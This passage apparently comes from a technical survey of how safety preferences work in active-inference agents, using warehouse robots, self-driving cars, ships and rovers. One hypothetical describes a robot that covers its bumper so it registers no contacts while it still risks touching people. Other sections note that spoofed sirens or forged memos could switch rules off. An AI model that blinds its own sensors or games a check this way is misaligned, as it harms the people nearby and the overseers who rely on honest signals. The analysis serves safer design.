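The probability of a policy is then proportional to exp(−G − H). In a maze with 100 squares, for example, an agent 12 steps from its target gets a penalty for moving to any square more than 11 steps from it. The backward search takes little compute because it needs only yes-or-no operations. In a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 360 arrangements of the balls, the agent could look 64 moves ahead within milliseconds.

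This long reach could matter for safety, because even an infinite penalty does not help an agent avoid outcomes beyond its planning horizon. A robot that plans two steps ahead may enter a narrow aisle in which contact is unavoidable at the fifth step. Friston and colleagues found a similar weakness in a simulated player of the video game Pong. The agent tried to avoid the unpredictable noise that followed a missed ball, but it noticed the danger only when a miss was imminent. In a wide, shallow box, where it had to move early, its rallies lasted at most four hits. When the researchers made hitting the ball an intended state, the agent played fluently after about three minutes of simulated time. Similarly, in the Tower of Hanoi, agents that looked one step ahead solved all 100 test problems with inductive planning, but only problems of up to four moves without it.

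The penalty for ineligible states is also finite. Friston and colleagues set it to the logarithm of a small value. In pymdp, a parameter with a default of 0.001 controls the penalty's strength. If this parameter is the small value, the default penalty is 6.9 nats, half the gap that a preferred probability of one in a million produces.

The MATLAB version of inductive planning has a stricter exclusion. Before it works backwards, it deletes transitions into states that have low probability under the preference prior, so no planned path can include them. Friston and colleagues demonstrated this in the maze, where the agent preferred white squares to black ones, which might, for example, deliver an electric shock. The agent first explored for 256 steps to learn which squares were which, and then had to reach a target. It took a shortcut across a black square when the log-preference gap was one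 nat, but took a path of about 20 steps entirely on white squares when the gap was four nats.

A gap of four nats is small, giving black squares a preferred probability of about 2%. Under ordinary scoring, the agent would step on one for any gain above four nats. The gap had a strong effect because it passed a cutoff, somewhere between one and four nats, beyond which the program deleted the transitions. Such a cutoff lets a designer impose a strict prohibition without extreme numbers, at least in the planned path.

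Deleting a transition works in the maze because each move there has only one result, so deleting the transition into a black square also deletes the move. The robot's fast route leads to contact in 5% of cases and a clear run in the other 95%. Deleting the transition to contact would leave the transition to a clear run, so the fast route would still count as a way to deliver the parcel. Friston and colleagues restrict the method to agents with precisely stated goals and precise knowledge of how states change.

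Inductive planning could even make the robot less safe. If the intended state is "parcel delivered", the slow route is a detour from the shortest path, so it receives the penalty for ineligible states. A penalty of 6.9 nats increases the fast route's lead, before accounting for contact, from 1 nat to 7.9 nats. The log-preference gap needed to keep the robot off the fast route then rises from 20.4 nats to about 161.

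## What happens when a safety preference and a task preference conflict?

When two preferences conflict, an active inference agent adds the penalties that each plan would incur under them and favours the plan with the lower total. A preference can rule out a plan outright only if it gives some outcome of that plan a probability of zero. For quantities that vary continuously, such as a robot's distance from a person, the result is usually a compromise that fully satisfies neither preference.

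### Adding up log-preferences

The addition comes from the structure of the preference prior. If C treats delivery and contact as independent, the preferred probability of any combination of the two is the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln C(delivery, contact) = ln C(delivery) + ln C(contact)

Under a strict order, the agent would compare plans on safety alone and consider the task only to break ties, just as someone sorting words alphabetically looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. A finite log-preference gap works like a strict order only while every available task gain is smaller than the penalty for the extra risk.

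Gains on different task preferences also add up. When contact had a preferred probability of 10⁻¹², the warehouse robot's slow route led by 0.35 nats. Suppose the designer adds two minor preferences, one for saving battery power and one for keeping the loading bay clear, and the fast route does better by 0.2 nats on each. The fast route then leads by 0.05 nats, even though the preferred probability of contact and the value of punctuality haven't changed. A designer who tested the rule against one task preference at a time would miss this.

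*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) models how people drive, using the precision of a preference to represent its priority. The simulated driver prefers to travel at the speed limit of 10 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and to accelerate and brake gently. It also has an absolute preference against "conflict", which means coming within 2 m of a pedestrian or leaving the lane. In one simulation, the driver approaches a parked bus and believes there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is standing behind it. It slows down, sees that nobody is there, and speeds up again.

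A finite preference against conflict might not have produced this caution. The penalty under a Gaussian preference is half the squared distance from its mean, divided by its variance, so driving 5 m/s below the limit adds 12.5 nats at every step. The driver plans four seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds, so the penalty over all 20 steps is 250 nats. If conflict had a preferred probability of one in a million, a 20% chance of it would add about 2.8 nats per step, or 55 nats even if the conflict lasted for the whole plan. Driving slowly past the bus would then score worse than driving on.

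### Preferences over distance

Suppose the warehouse robot has to pass someone standing in an aisle. Its shortest path runs 0.5 m from the person, so its task preference is a Gaussian that peaks at 0.5 m, with a precision of 1 (a standard deviation of 1 m). Its safety preference peaks at 2 m and has a precision of 9 (a standard deviation of 33 cm). Apart from a constant, passing at a distance d costs

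½ × 1 × (d − 0.5)² + ½ × 9 × (d − 2)²

The cost is lowest at the average of the two preferred distances, weighted by their precisions:

d = (1 × 0.5 + 9 × 2) / (1 + 9) = 1.85 m

The robot therefore passes 15 cm too close. Raising the safety precision to 99 makes it pass at 1.985 m, and a precision of 1,499 would still leave it a millimetre short. The shortfall is the distance between the two peaks (1.5 m) multiplied by the task's share of the total precision, so no finite safety precision removes it. If an urgent parcel raises the task precision from 1 to 9, a robot with a safety precision of 9 passes at 1.25 m, halfway between the two peaks.

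The robot always gives up some safety because a Gaussian is flat at its peak. When it moves from 2 m to 1.99 m, the safety preference loses 0.00045 nats and the task preference gains about 0.015, more than thirty times as much. The safety loss grows with each further centimetre, and the robot stops where the rates of loss and gain are equal.

A Gaussian also penalizes caution, since passing at 3 m incurs the same penalty as passing at 1 m. A designer could take advantage of this by placing the peak farther out. With a safety preference that peaks at 2.17 m, the robot passes at 2 m. But that margin is right for only one task precision. If the task precision doubles, the robot passes at 1.86 m.

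Changing the shape of the safety preference can have more effect than sharpening it. The table compares two Gaussians with two other shapes. One is flat beyond 2 m and loses 5 nats for every metre below that. The other gives distances below 2 m zero probability, and its density rises linearly from 2 m to a peak at 4 m.

| Safety preference | Passing distance, task precision 1 | Passing distance, task precision 10 |
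|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, precision 9 | 1.85 m | 1.21 m |
| Gaussian, precision 99 | 1.985 m | 1.86 m |
| Steady slope below 2 m | 2.00 m | 1.00 m |
| Zero below 2 m | 2.50 m | 2.06 m |

The safety preference with a steady slope holds the robot at exactly 2 m when the task preference is weak, because moving the first centimetre inside the limit loses 0.05 nats on safety and gains only 0.015 on the task. When the task preference is ten times as precise, that centimetre gains 0.15 nats, and the robot moves well inside the limit. Only the safety preference that assigns zero probability to distances below 2 m keeps the robot outside the limit at any task precision.

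Engström and colleagues use a similar edge for lane keeping. Their preference for lateral position is a triangle that peaks at the centre of the lane and falls to zero at its boundaries. In one simulation, the driver moved left within its lane to see behind the bus and learned about a second earlier that the road was clear. Positions with a clear view offered about 75 more units of information gain, which outweighed the preference for the centre. However, no amount of information gain would have justified leaving the lane, because the preference outside it is zero.

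The precision of a preference affects the agent's choice only if the agent has something to weigh the preference against. *JAXbounce* (2026) is a Pong-like benchmark for active inference. Its agent has a Gaussian preference on a collision signal, with a variance meant to control how strongly the agent favors the preferred value. But when the score leaves out information gain, the variance cannot change which plan scores best.

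In some robot controllers, a similar average distorts the robot's belief about where it is. *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (2022) examines a controller whose belief is a weighted sum of the sensor measurement and the goal. If the sensor reads 1.5 m, the goal is 2 m and the weights are equal, the believed distance is 1.75 m. A robot that is too close to someone would therefore overestimate the distance between them. If the controller also estimates its sensor's precision, the estimate is wrong because it compares the measurements with a belief already shifted toward the goal. The paper attributes this flaw to the controller's design, not to active inference in general.

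### A car, a full line and a siren

Other conflicts allow no compromise. In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) simulated a self-driving car that has to decide whether to cross a solid centre line to let an emergency vehicle pass. The car must either cross the line or stay in its lane, and the right choice may depend on the circumstances.

Constant and colleagues borrow from the economic analysis of law the view that a law changes the context, which determines which of several standing preferences applies. They compare this to someone who prefers ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter. The alternative views are that a law changes what people want, or what they expect to happen if they act. In the model, C becomes a table of "context-dependent preferences", with separate preferences for each context, and the context is a hidden state that the agent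 has to infer.

The car's model has three kinds of hidden state:

- Location has four values: the start, a decision point, the crossing and the target in the right-hand lane.
- The first legal context is either "stay" or "cross", depending on whether ordinary traffic rules allow a lane change.
- The second legal context is either "normal" or "emergency".

The car observes four kinds of outcome. It always sees its location. It sees whether the line is full or dashed only at the decision point and the crossing, and this reveals the first context with certainty. It hears a siren with a probability of 87.5% in an emergency and 12.5% otherwise. It hears other drivers honk if it crosses when it should have stayed in its lane. The car initially assigns a probability of 12.5% to an emergency. At each step it can stay where it is or steer onwards.

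The car has preferences about only two kinds of outcome, being in the target lane and honking. It prefers the target lane mildly in the normal context and much more strongly in an emergency. Its aversion to honking is the same in both contexts and is strong enough to keep it in its current lane unless there is an emergency.

Constant and colleagues ran the car for ten decisions in each of seven conditions:

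| Condition | Line | Emergency | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | No | Moved to the decision point and stayed in its lane |
| 2 | Full | Yes | Crossed without waiting, and other drivers honked |
| 3 | Dashed | No | Crossed without waiting |
| 4 | Dashed | Yes | Crossed without waiting, with growing confidence |
| 5 | Full, then dashed | No | Waited at the decision point and crossed once the line was dashed |
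| 6 | Full, then dashed | Yes | Crossed while the line was full, and other drivers honked |
| 7 | Full, then dashed | Begins partway through | Waited slightly longer than in condition 6, then crossed |

An example with invented numbers shows how addition produces this pattern. Suppose each step in the target lane adds 1 nat normally and 3 nats in an emergency, and honking subtracts 4 nats. The car can plan four steps ahead, so if it crosses from the decision point, it is on the line for one step and in the target lane for three. Ignoring information gain, crossing adds 3 nats and subtracts 4 in the normal context, so the car stays. In an emergency, crossing adds 9 and subtracts 4, so the car crosses. A car that planned six steps ahead would cross the full line even without an emergency, because five steps in the target lane would add 5 nats, more than the 4 that honking subtracts. Lengthening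 an agent's planning horizon can therefore change which preference determines its action.

The siren leaves the aversion to honking as strong as before and makes the target lane more attractive. Other drivers' honking is the car's only reason not to cross a full line, so it would cross on an empty road, where it expected no honking. A designer who wants a rule to hold when nobody is there to react has to put the violation itself into C, not only the reaction to it.

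Constant and colleagues remark that a designer could also adjust the precision of preferences, so that more precise ones outweigh less precise ones and their ranking reverses. They did not explore this in their simulations, though the emergency comes close to an example. The target is the only location with a nonzero preference, so making it more attractive has the same effect as raising the precision of all the location preferences. But the researchers did not vary that precision step by step to find where the car's behaviour changes, which a designer would need to know.

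They did track policy precision, which they treat as the car's confidence in its plan. It stayed low while the car was unsure whether there was an emergency and rose when a siren resolved the uncertainty. They interpret low confidence as vigilance and suggest that a coloured light on the roof could display it to other drivers. Low confidence also has a drawback for a safety rule, because low policy precision makes lapses more likely, and the car had low confidence when it obeyed the full line in condition 1.

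Constant and colleagues say they chose the parameters to illustrate what the approach can do. The model serves one task and doesn't learn from experience, and they describe it as a module that a larger system could use. The simulation shows that a single set of preferences can produce both obedience and a justified exception, without a separate program for each situation. It provides little evidence about how often such a car would go wrong, because they had already specified how lines, sirens and honking relate to the law and had picked preferences under which the model would choose the lawful action.

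A few runs can miss the effect of false sirens. If false sirens were as common on the simulated road as the car's model assumes, about three out of four ten-step drives without an emergency would include at least one, but the car heard none in condition 1. A stricter test would run each condition many times and count how often a false siren makes the car cross a full line.

### Should priorities depend on context?

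Designers cannot foresee every legitimate exception to a rule. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) argue in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* that autonomous systems will inevitably meet situations in which no course of action satisfies every rule. They illustrate this with simulations of an autonomous naval ship.

Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 cases in which a ship returning to port on urgent orders discovers that a sailor has fallen overboard. The ship can turn back and search, but only until its fuel runs low. They first used a weighted trade-off between rescuing the sailor and reaching port. Some weights seemed to strike a sensible balance, but in some cases the ship turned for home after spotting the sailor. This violates a widely held norm that a rescue becomes a duty once the victim has been found. Another policy, which let the ship give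 up only while the sailor was still missing, never abandoned a sailor in sight and did nearly as well overall.

This counts against purely additive trade-offs, at least those that ignore whether the ship has found the sailor. A fixed ranking of rules fails in another scenario, where pirates attack four merchant vessels at once and the ship can reach only one in time. All four rescues fall under the same duty, so ranking the duties doesn't settle which vessel to save. Of the three strategies Jones and colleagues compared, the best was to weigh the ransom the pirates could demand for each vessel against the chance of arriving in time. The sailor case is hard to dismiss, even though the researchers designed these scenarios to make their point and did not study what people would decide.

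Each exception to a rule offers a way to switch the rule off. In the model of Constant and colleagues, the car starts with a 12.5% belief in an emergency. A siren is seven times as likely in an emergency as otherwise, so hearing one raises the belief to 50%, and hearing a second raises it to 87.5% if the context doesn't change in between. Anyone with a loudspeaker and a recording of a siren could make the car cross a full line. The naval ship has a similar weakness. In another scenario, it reads in a memo that merchant vessels of all sizes are now getting water cannons to fend off pirates. Taking such memos into account can help the ship make better choices, but someone could also misdirect it with a forged one.

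Designers should require much stronger evidence for contexts that relax a rule than for contexts that tighten one. Spotting the sailor makes a duty stricter, so a mistaken sighting wastes the ship's fuel and time. The siren relaxes a restriction, so a mistake there leads directly to the behaviour that the restriction was meant to prevent. Tightening a rule can also do harm if the rule pulls the agent away from something important.

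The way a designer writes an exception to one safety rule can also weaken the others. Suppose the car also has a fixed log-preference gap of 30 nats against a collision, and crossing the line carries some risk of one. With the invented numbers from before, an emergency triples the value of the target lane, so crossing gains 9 nats and loses 4 to the honking. The net gain of 5 nats justifies a collision risk of up to 17%. The designer could instead leave the target lane at 3 nats and cut the penalty for the honking to a third. Without a risk of collision, the car would make the same choice between crossing and staying. But crossing would now gain only 1.7 nats, enough to justify a collision risk of at most 5.6%. Lowering the penalty for one violation confines the exception to that rule, which raising the value of the task doesn't do because it weakens every safety rule.

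These considerations favour letting the log-preference gap vary with context for some safety preferences but not others. It can vary for conventions such as lane markings, which need exceptions and where a mistaken exception often does little damage. Few real situations call for hitting a pedestrian, and a mistaken exception could be fatal, so that gap should be fixed. It also has to be wide enough to outweigh the task preference in the context where the task is worth most.

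### Filtering plans before weighing them

A designer can also keep safety out of the sum altogether. Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues (2024), in *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference*, developed a robot planner that uses active inference only for choices among plans that already satisfy the rules. It works in three steps:

1. The designer writes the task and its safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The planner considers only plans that satisfy the whole statement.
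2. Among these, it keeps the plans that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on one. The robot learns the costs from experience, so this set is an estimate that improves over time.
3. It picks the remaining plan with the lowest expected free energy, under a Gaussian preference over the costs.

Amorese and colleagues call the logical statement a hard constraint and the objectives soft ones. In one of their examples, a simulated Mars rover collects samples and delivers them to a depot. Its rule is that if it drives through sand, it must wash before it returns to base. The rover's operator prefers trips that take about 90 minutes and expose the rover to about 6 micrograys of radiation. At first the rover found only routes through the sand, so it had to wash every time. After 150 trips it had estimated the available trade-offs fairly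 accurately and often chose the one its operator preferred. No preference about time could have made the rover skip a required wash, because the planner never generated a plan that did so.

The second step, a Pareto filter, is needed because Gaussian preferences can penalize a trip for being too fast. The rover's preference for time has a variance of 140, so a 60-minute trip gets a penalty about 3.2 nats higher than a 90-minute trip with the same radiation. The Gaussian alone would therefore favor the slower trip. The filter prevents this by removing the 90-minute trip whenever a faster one with no more radiation exists.

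The width of the preference controls how widely the robot explores. Amorese and colleagues compared their method with random selection, a weighted sum and another scoring rule in 750 randomly generated grid worlds. With a very wide preference, the active inference robot behaved much like one that chose at random among the Pareto-optimal plans. With a very narrow one, it settled on trade-offs close to the preferred point and learned little about the rest. With a moderate width, it tended to choose better plans and learn the trade-offs more completely than with the other methods. The extra reasoning made each selection slower, taking an average of 0.6 seconds compared with less than a millisecond for the alternatives.

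Amorese and colleagues object to weighted sums because they add quantities in different units, such as seconds and joules, and because the user must know how to compare them. A log-preference avoids the problem of units, since measuring time in seconds instead of minutes changes the variance to match and leaves the nats the same. But someone still has to decide how the quantities compare. The rover's variances of 140 for time and 70 for radiation imply that a trip 12 minutes off target is about as bad as one that is 8 micrograys off. A user may find it easier to state a preferred outcome and a tolerance than a weight.

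The designer must also decide which concerns belong in the logic and which in the preference. In a test with a real robot arm, the task was to load a pitcher and a fragile glass jar into a dishwasher and then dry them. The logical statement covered the order of the steps. The risk of breaking the jar was one of the objectives, so the robot could trade it against time. The researchers measured this risk by how high and how long the arm held the jar above the floor. With a preference for low risk, the robot put the pitcher on a high rack, but dried the jar by hand and placed it on the floor, which took longer. A user in a hurry could have chosen a preference that put the jar at greater risk. That trade is reasonable for a jar, but a person's safety would have to go into the logical statement to get the same protection as the order of the steps.

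In the warehouse aisle, the filter would remove every path that passes closer than 2 m to the person. The robot would then follow its task preference and take the closest remaining path, at exactly 2 m, however urgent the parcel. The filter can also handle exceptions. The rover's washing rule already applies only after the rover has driven through sand, and a designer could write "never cross a full line unless an emergency vehicle is approaching" in the same way. Raising the value of the task could not trigger that exception, although a false siren could.

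The guarantee holds only if each action leads to exactly one next state, as with the deletion of transitions in inductive planning. Amorese and colleagues leave actions with several possible results to future work. In the warehouse, even the slow route carries a 0.1% chance of contact. A filter that removed every plan with any chance of contact would leave the robot waiting where it is, so the designer would have to set a maximum acceptable chance.

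## How do the agent's beliefs about the world change the force of a constraint?

The penalty for a risky plan is the log-preference gap multiplied by the probability that the agent's own model assigns to a violation. An agent that wrongly thinks a violation is unlikely will therefore give the plan only a small penalty, even if the constraint is very sharp.

### An underestimated risk

Suppose the warehouse robot's model puts the fast route's chance of contact at 0.5%, while the real figure is still 5%. The model's estimate of the extra risk over the slow route falls from 4.9 percentage points to 0.4, and the penalty on the fast route falls in proportion.

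| Gap (nats) | Charge if the model says 5% | Better-scoring route | Charge if the model says 0.5% | Better-scoring route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 0.68 | Fast, by 0.32 | 0.06 | Fast, by 0.94 |
| 27.6 | 1.35 | Slow, by 0.35 | 0.11 | Fast, by 0.89 |
| 36.8 | 1.81 | Slow, by 0.81 | 0.15 | Fast, by 0.85 |

The robot now switches to the slow route only when the gap passes 1/0.004, or 250 nats, instead of 20.4. A gap of that size corresponds to a preferred probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is far too small to store as a single-precision number. A higher policy precision makes the robot take the dangerous route more often, because it follows its mistaken ranking more consistently. With a gap of 36.8 nats and a policy precision of 16, the odds in favour of the dangerous route are more than 800,000 to 1.

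A short lucky streak can produce such an error. Suppose the robot learns by counting outcomes, and its counts for contact and no contact both start at 0.1, the starting value that Grimbly and colleagues give their foraging agent. After 20 runs without contact, it estimates the risk of contact at 0.1/20.2, or about 0.5%. If the true risk is 5%, the chance of 20 clear runs in a row is 36%. Without the starting counts, the estimate would be exactly zero. The contact term would then be zero whatever the preference, so even a preferred probability of zero would not keep the robot off the fast route.

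This failure also occurs in robot navigation. In *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025) gave small wheeled robots the task of reaching a destination without hitting obstacles. The robots' model of their own movement came from data to which the researchers had deliberately added position errors. In simulation, a robot that minimised free energy under this model crashed unless the shortest path happened to be clear. Planning further ahead didn't help. With an accurate model, the robot completed the task, so the crashes came from the model and not from the way the robot scored its plans. The preferred distribution described only the destination, and a separate penalty handled obstacle avoidance. But the robot averaged that penalty over predicted positions, just as it would average a log-preference.

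Shafiei and colleagues propose that the agent should choose the plan that does best in the worst case. The agent considers every model of the world whose divergence from the learned one is below a set radius, and judges each action by the model that makes it look worst. A robot using this method completed the task in all the navigation experiments, including runs on real hardware. In a simulation of a four-legged walking robot, an agent without the method entered a failed state in 6% of episodes, while an agent with it never did.

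In the warehouse, a radius of 0.071 nats around the mistaken 0.5% is just wide enough to include the true 5%. But if the robot uses the same radius for the slow route, the worst case there rises from 0.1% to 2.9%, and the difference between the routes shrinks to 2.1 percentage points. Counting only the penalty for contact, the robot then needs a gap of about 48 nats to choose the slow route. If it knows the slow route well enough to use a much smaller radius there, the required gap falls back close to 20.4 nats. The correction therefore works best when the agent knows which parts of its model are unreliable.

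Too much doubt can also cause a crash. When Shafiei and colleagues increased the radius by 50%, one robot hit an obstacle while driving towards its goal. With a large radius, the score depends almost entirely on how uncertain the agent is about each action. This robot was least uncertain about the actions that led to the goal, so it chose them despite the obstacle.

### Preferring observations or preferring states

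A designer can forbid the observation "the bumper registers a contact" or the hidden state "the robot is touching a person". If the bumper is perfect, the two rules have the same effect. Otherwise, the force of the first rule also depends on how well the agent thinks the bumper works. Let d be the probability that the bumper registers a real contact and f the probability that it registers a false one. The fast route's extra charge is then

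(d − f) × 0.049 × L

The gap needed to keep the robot off the fast route rises from 20.4 to 20.8 nats when d is 99% and f is 1%, and to 102 nats when d is 60% and f is 40%. If the agent believes the bumper's readings are pure noise, d equals f and the rule has no force. Lowering the likelihood precision can therefore weaken a constraint on observations without changing the preferences.

The agent can also lower d itself. Suppose the robot is able to cover its bumper, at no cost, before it sets off on the fast route. It then expects to register no contact, although it still expects to touch a person in 5% of runs. With a gap of 36.8 nats, the plans score as follows, counting lateness, the charge for registered contacts and the information gained from the bumper:

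| Plan | Chance of touching a person | Expected free energy, up to a constant (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route, bumper working | 5% | 1.64 |
| Slow route, bumper working | 0.1% | 1.03 |
| Fast route, bumper covered | 5% | 0 |

The robot chooses to cover its bumper because doing so lowers the expected penalty by 1.84 nats and loses only 0.20 nats of information about whether it has hit anyone. The ambiguity term does not discourage this, because it penalizes readings that are unpredictable in a given state, and a covered bumper always gives the same reading, so its ambiguity is zero. A sharper preference favors covering the bumper even more, since the slow route still has a small expected penalty while the covered bumper has none.

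A preference over states removes this incentive, since the penalty for the fast route is 0.05 × L whether or not the bumper is covered. But *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022), a survey of deep-learning versions of active inference, notes that such preferences require the designer to know both the model and the preferred states in advance. Preferences over observations require only snapshots of the environment in the right condition, though rich inputs such as camera images make these hard to match. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) recommends state preferences where the designer already knows part of the environment and has written it into the transition model. A warehouse robot whose model contains a variable for "touching a person" would qualify. But Champion and colleagues warn that hidden states learned by a neural network may be tangled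 together and hard to interpret, so the designer may not find one that means "touching a person".

Preferences over states still depend on the sensors, because the robot learns from sensor data how likely each route is to cause a collision. If the bumper misses contacts and the robot treats it as reliable, the robot will record runs in which it hit someone as collision-free. It will then predict a lower risk of collision on the fast route, which reduces the penalty for taking that route.

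### Which preferences over observations are consistent?

A single definition of expected free energy yields all four formulas in use only if the preferences are compatible with A. For a preference over observations, C_o, Champion and colleagues write this condition as

C_o = A C_s

where C_s is a probability distribution over states. Each column of A gives the probabilities of the observations in one state, so a consistent preference over observations has to be a weighted average of those columns.

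Their example has two states and two observations. The first observation has a probability of 60% in the first state and 40% in the second, and the designer wants it to occur 80% of the time. No mixture of the two states makes it occur more than 60% of the time. Solving for the state preferences that would produce 80% gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1, which no rescaling can make valid. With this sensor, the log-preference gap between the two observations can be at most ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 nats, if the preference is to be consistent.

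The limit is severe for safety rules. If the bumper registers a contact at least 1% of the time in every state, the gap can be at most ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6 nats. A consistent gap of 20.4 nats would require a bumper that gives a false alarm no more than about once in 700 million readings. The designer is free to choose any preference only if every state produces its own distinct observation with certainty.

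An agent can still act on an inconsistent preference, but the state-based score is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the observation-based score. A designer therefore can't assume that a rule tested in one form will work the same way in the other. Champion and colleagues expect particular trouble if an agent has separate preferences over states and observations. A safety designer might naturally create both, for example by forbidding the state "touching a person" and also setting a preference about bumper readings.

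Both forms have theoretical drawbacks. According to Champion and colleagues, risk over states plus ambiguity can be derived from the assumption that the agent aims to reach its preferred states, but it yields only two of the four formulas in use. Risk over observations plus ambiguity yields all four, given a consistent preference, but nobody has yet derived it from first principles in the general case. For a safety rule, the practical considerations seem more important. State preferences close the covered-bumper loophole and always meet the consistency condition.

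### When a preference changes what the agent believes

So far, the preference prior has affected only how the agent scores its plans, but some versions of active inference put it into the model that the agent uses to interpret its observations. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a biased model, which tends to predict that the agent's preferences will be fulfilled. The paper contrasts this with control as inference, a related method from reinforcement learning that adds a separate variable for whether each step went well and leaves the model of the world unchanged. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) draws the same distinction.

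This bias can be dangerous for a safety rule. Suppose the robot is on the fast route and its bumper registers a contact. The bumper detects 99% of real contacts and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. Starting from the correct 5% risk, Bayes' rule gives an 84% probability that the robot has touched someone. Now suppose the designer replaces the 5% with the preferred probability of contact, one in a million. The same alarm then raises the robot's belief in a contact to only 0.01%, so it ignores the alarm and keeps driving.

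Sharpening the preference makes this worse. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a contact by 99, which adds 4.6 nats to the log odds. If the gap is 36.8 nats, eight independent alarms in a row raise the robot's belief in a contact only to about even odds. A designer who sharpens the preference further to prevent contact would therefore make the robot slower to notice one. The controller in *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* had a milder form of this error: a goal of 2 m pulled its estimate of the distance away from the sensor's reading.

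A related mistake is to let the agent adjust its predictions about the future freely. Millidge and colleagues explain that the agent must treat the model's account of how states change as fixed, apart from the effects of its own actions. Otherwise, it acts as though it could change the world's dynamics to avoid bad outcomes, and it becomes risk-seeking. On the fast route, the robot could predict a clear run. The model gives a clear run a probability of 95%, so the penalty for diverging from the model is only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats, and the prediction contains no contact to penalize. The 5% risk could never add a larger penalty than that, even if the preferred probability of contact were zero. The robot would therefore always take the fast route to gain one nat of punctuality.

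Champion and colleagues prove that the confusion can force an agent's initial beliefs about states to equal its preferences about states. This happens when a theory assumes that preferences change neither the probability of an observation given a state nor the probability of a state given an observation. In the notation of the generative model, D must then equal C, so the agent has to start out believing that the world is already as it wants it. They trace the problem to a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston and find that more recent treatments avoid it.

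Their remedy is to keep the forecast and the target separate, and use the agent's preferences only to score the forecast. A robot built this way keeps the correct 84% belief after the alarm, and its forecast for the fast route stays at 5% however sharp the target becomes. Information gain depends only on the forecast, so the agent can still explore deliberately. Control as inference also keeps beliefs and goals separate, but Millidge and colleagues point out that it explores only at random.

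A designer can also protect each of the two distributions against error separately. The wheeled robots' worst case covered errors in the model of the world. *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity* (Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo, 2026) applies a worst case to the other distribution, the one the agent compares its forecast against, which may simply describe a desired configuration. This problem is mathematically harder because the search for the worst case can have several local solutions. The paper develops an algorithm for it and illustrates it on a simulated pendulum that the controller has to swing upright.

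### How sharp goals affect learning

An agent's preferences affect its model even when inference doesn't use them, because they determine where the agent goes and therefore what it experiences and learns from. The grid experiment by Torresan and colleagues, which used hard and soft goals, illustrates one consequence.

Each episode there lasted five steps, which allowed four moves. Only six of the 256 possible four-move sequences led from the starting corner to the goal. The agents saw their position perfectly, and their scores included a bonus for learning what each move did. Agents with a preferred square for every step soon settled on one of the six paths, but they learned less about how moves work in the rest of the grid. Agents that knew only the final goal made more mistakes but eventually found all six paths. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something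 blocked a path, though they did not test this.

Knowing only the final goal also had a drawback, as these agents' success rate dropped sharply after about 50 episodes. It soon recovered, and in most later episodes at least 60% of them reached the goal. An agent that succeeded in every episode would have spent 20% of its time on the final square. Agents with soft goals spent 15% of their time there, and those with hard goals spent 14.2%. With only ten agents of each kind, such a small difference is weak evidence that soft goals work better.

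Part of the trouble was that unfamiliar plans scored too well. Suppose a hard goal gives the final square a preferred probability of 0.992 and each of the other eight squares 0.001. A step that certainly lands on one of those eight has a risk of 6.9 nats. If the agent instead spreads its forecast evenly over all nine squares because it doesn't know where the step will lead, the risk is only 3.9 nats. A successful path crosses three other squares before it reaches the goal, so its risk totals 20.7 nats. A completely unfamiliar plan totals only 15.8 nats over the same four steps, so it looks better than the plan that works. Preferred squares along the way remove the problem because the right path then matches the preference at every step.

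The agents still reached the goal fairly often, for two reasons. A second term in the policy probabilities penalized plans whose consequences were very uncertain. The agents also chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next, so a single overrated plan rarely determined the choice.

Ignorance affects a sharp prohibition differently from a sharp goal, and its effect depends on how the model divides up the possibilities. If the robot knows nothing about a new route and gives contact a 50% chance, a gap of 13.8 nats adds a penalty of 6.9 nats, which strongly discourages it from trying the route. But if the model has 1,000 squares, only one of which could involve touching a person, and the robot spreads its forecast evenly over them, the predicted chance of contact is 0.1%. The penalty is then 0.014 nats, which is too small to make the robot careful, even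 though it is just as ignorant as before.

The grid had no forbidden squares, so it could not show which of these effects would dominate. The world was also tiny, every move had a fixed result, and the preferences were about states that the agents could see directly. In a warehouse with hidden people and uncertain outcomes, the relative strength of these effects could be different.

### Better information or stronger preferences

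Grimbly and colleagues tested what happens when an agent in danger either improves its information or changes its preferences. Their simulated animal lives on a six-by-six grid with one food tile and one water tile. It dies if its hunger, thirst or oxygen level reaches a lethal limit. The animal's food and water reserves each fall by one level per step. Drinking restores a third of the thirst range, but the animal is under water while it drinks and loses two levels of oxygen per step. On land, it regains one level of oxygen per step. It plans three steps ahead and senses its bodily needs only through noisy signals. It knows how its body changes, but has to learn how reliable the signals are.

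In the baseline condition, each of the three signals is correct 65% of the time. The first intervention raises the accuracy of the signal for the need that seems most urgent to 90%, and lowers the other two to 52.5% to keep the total the same. The second makes food more attractive when the animal believes it is hungry and water more attractive when it believes it is thirsty. The researchers ran each condition on 11 layouts of the grid with eight random seeds. Each run had 20 episodes of up to 120 steps.

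| Condition | Share of the episode survived | Gain over baseline, 95% interval | Change in average distance from the nearest lethal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.56 | | |
| Better signal for the urgent need | 0.83 | 0.12 to 0.44 | +0.01 |
| Stronger preference for the needed resource | 0.67 | −0.06 to 0.27 | +0.05 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.18 to 0.56 | +0.11 |

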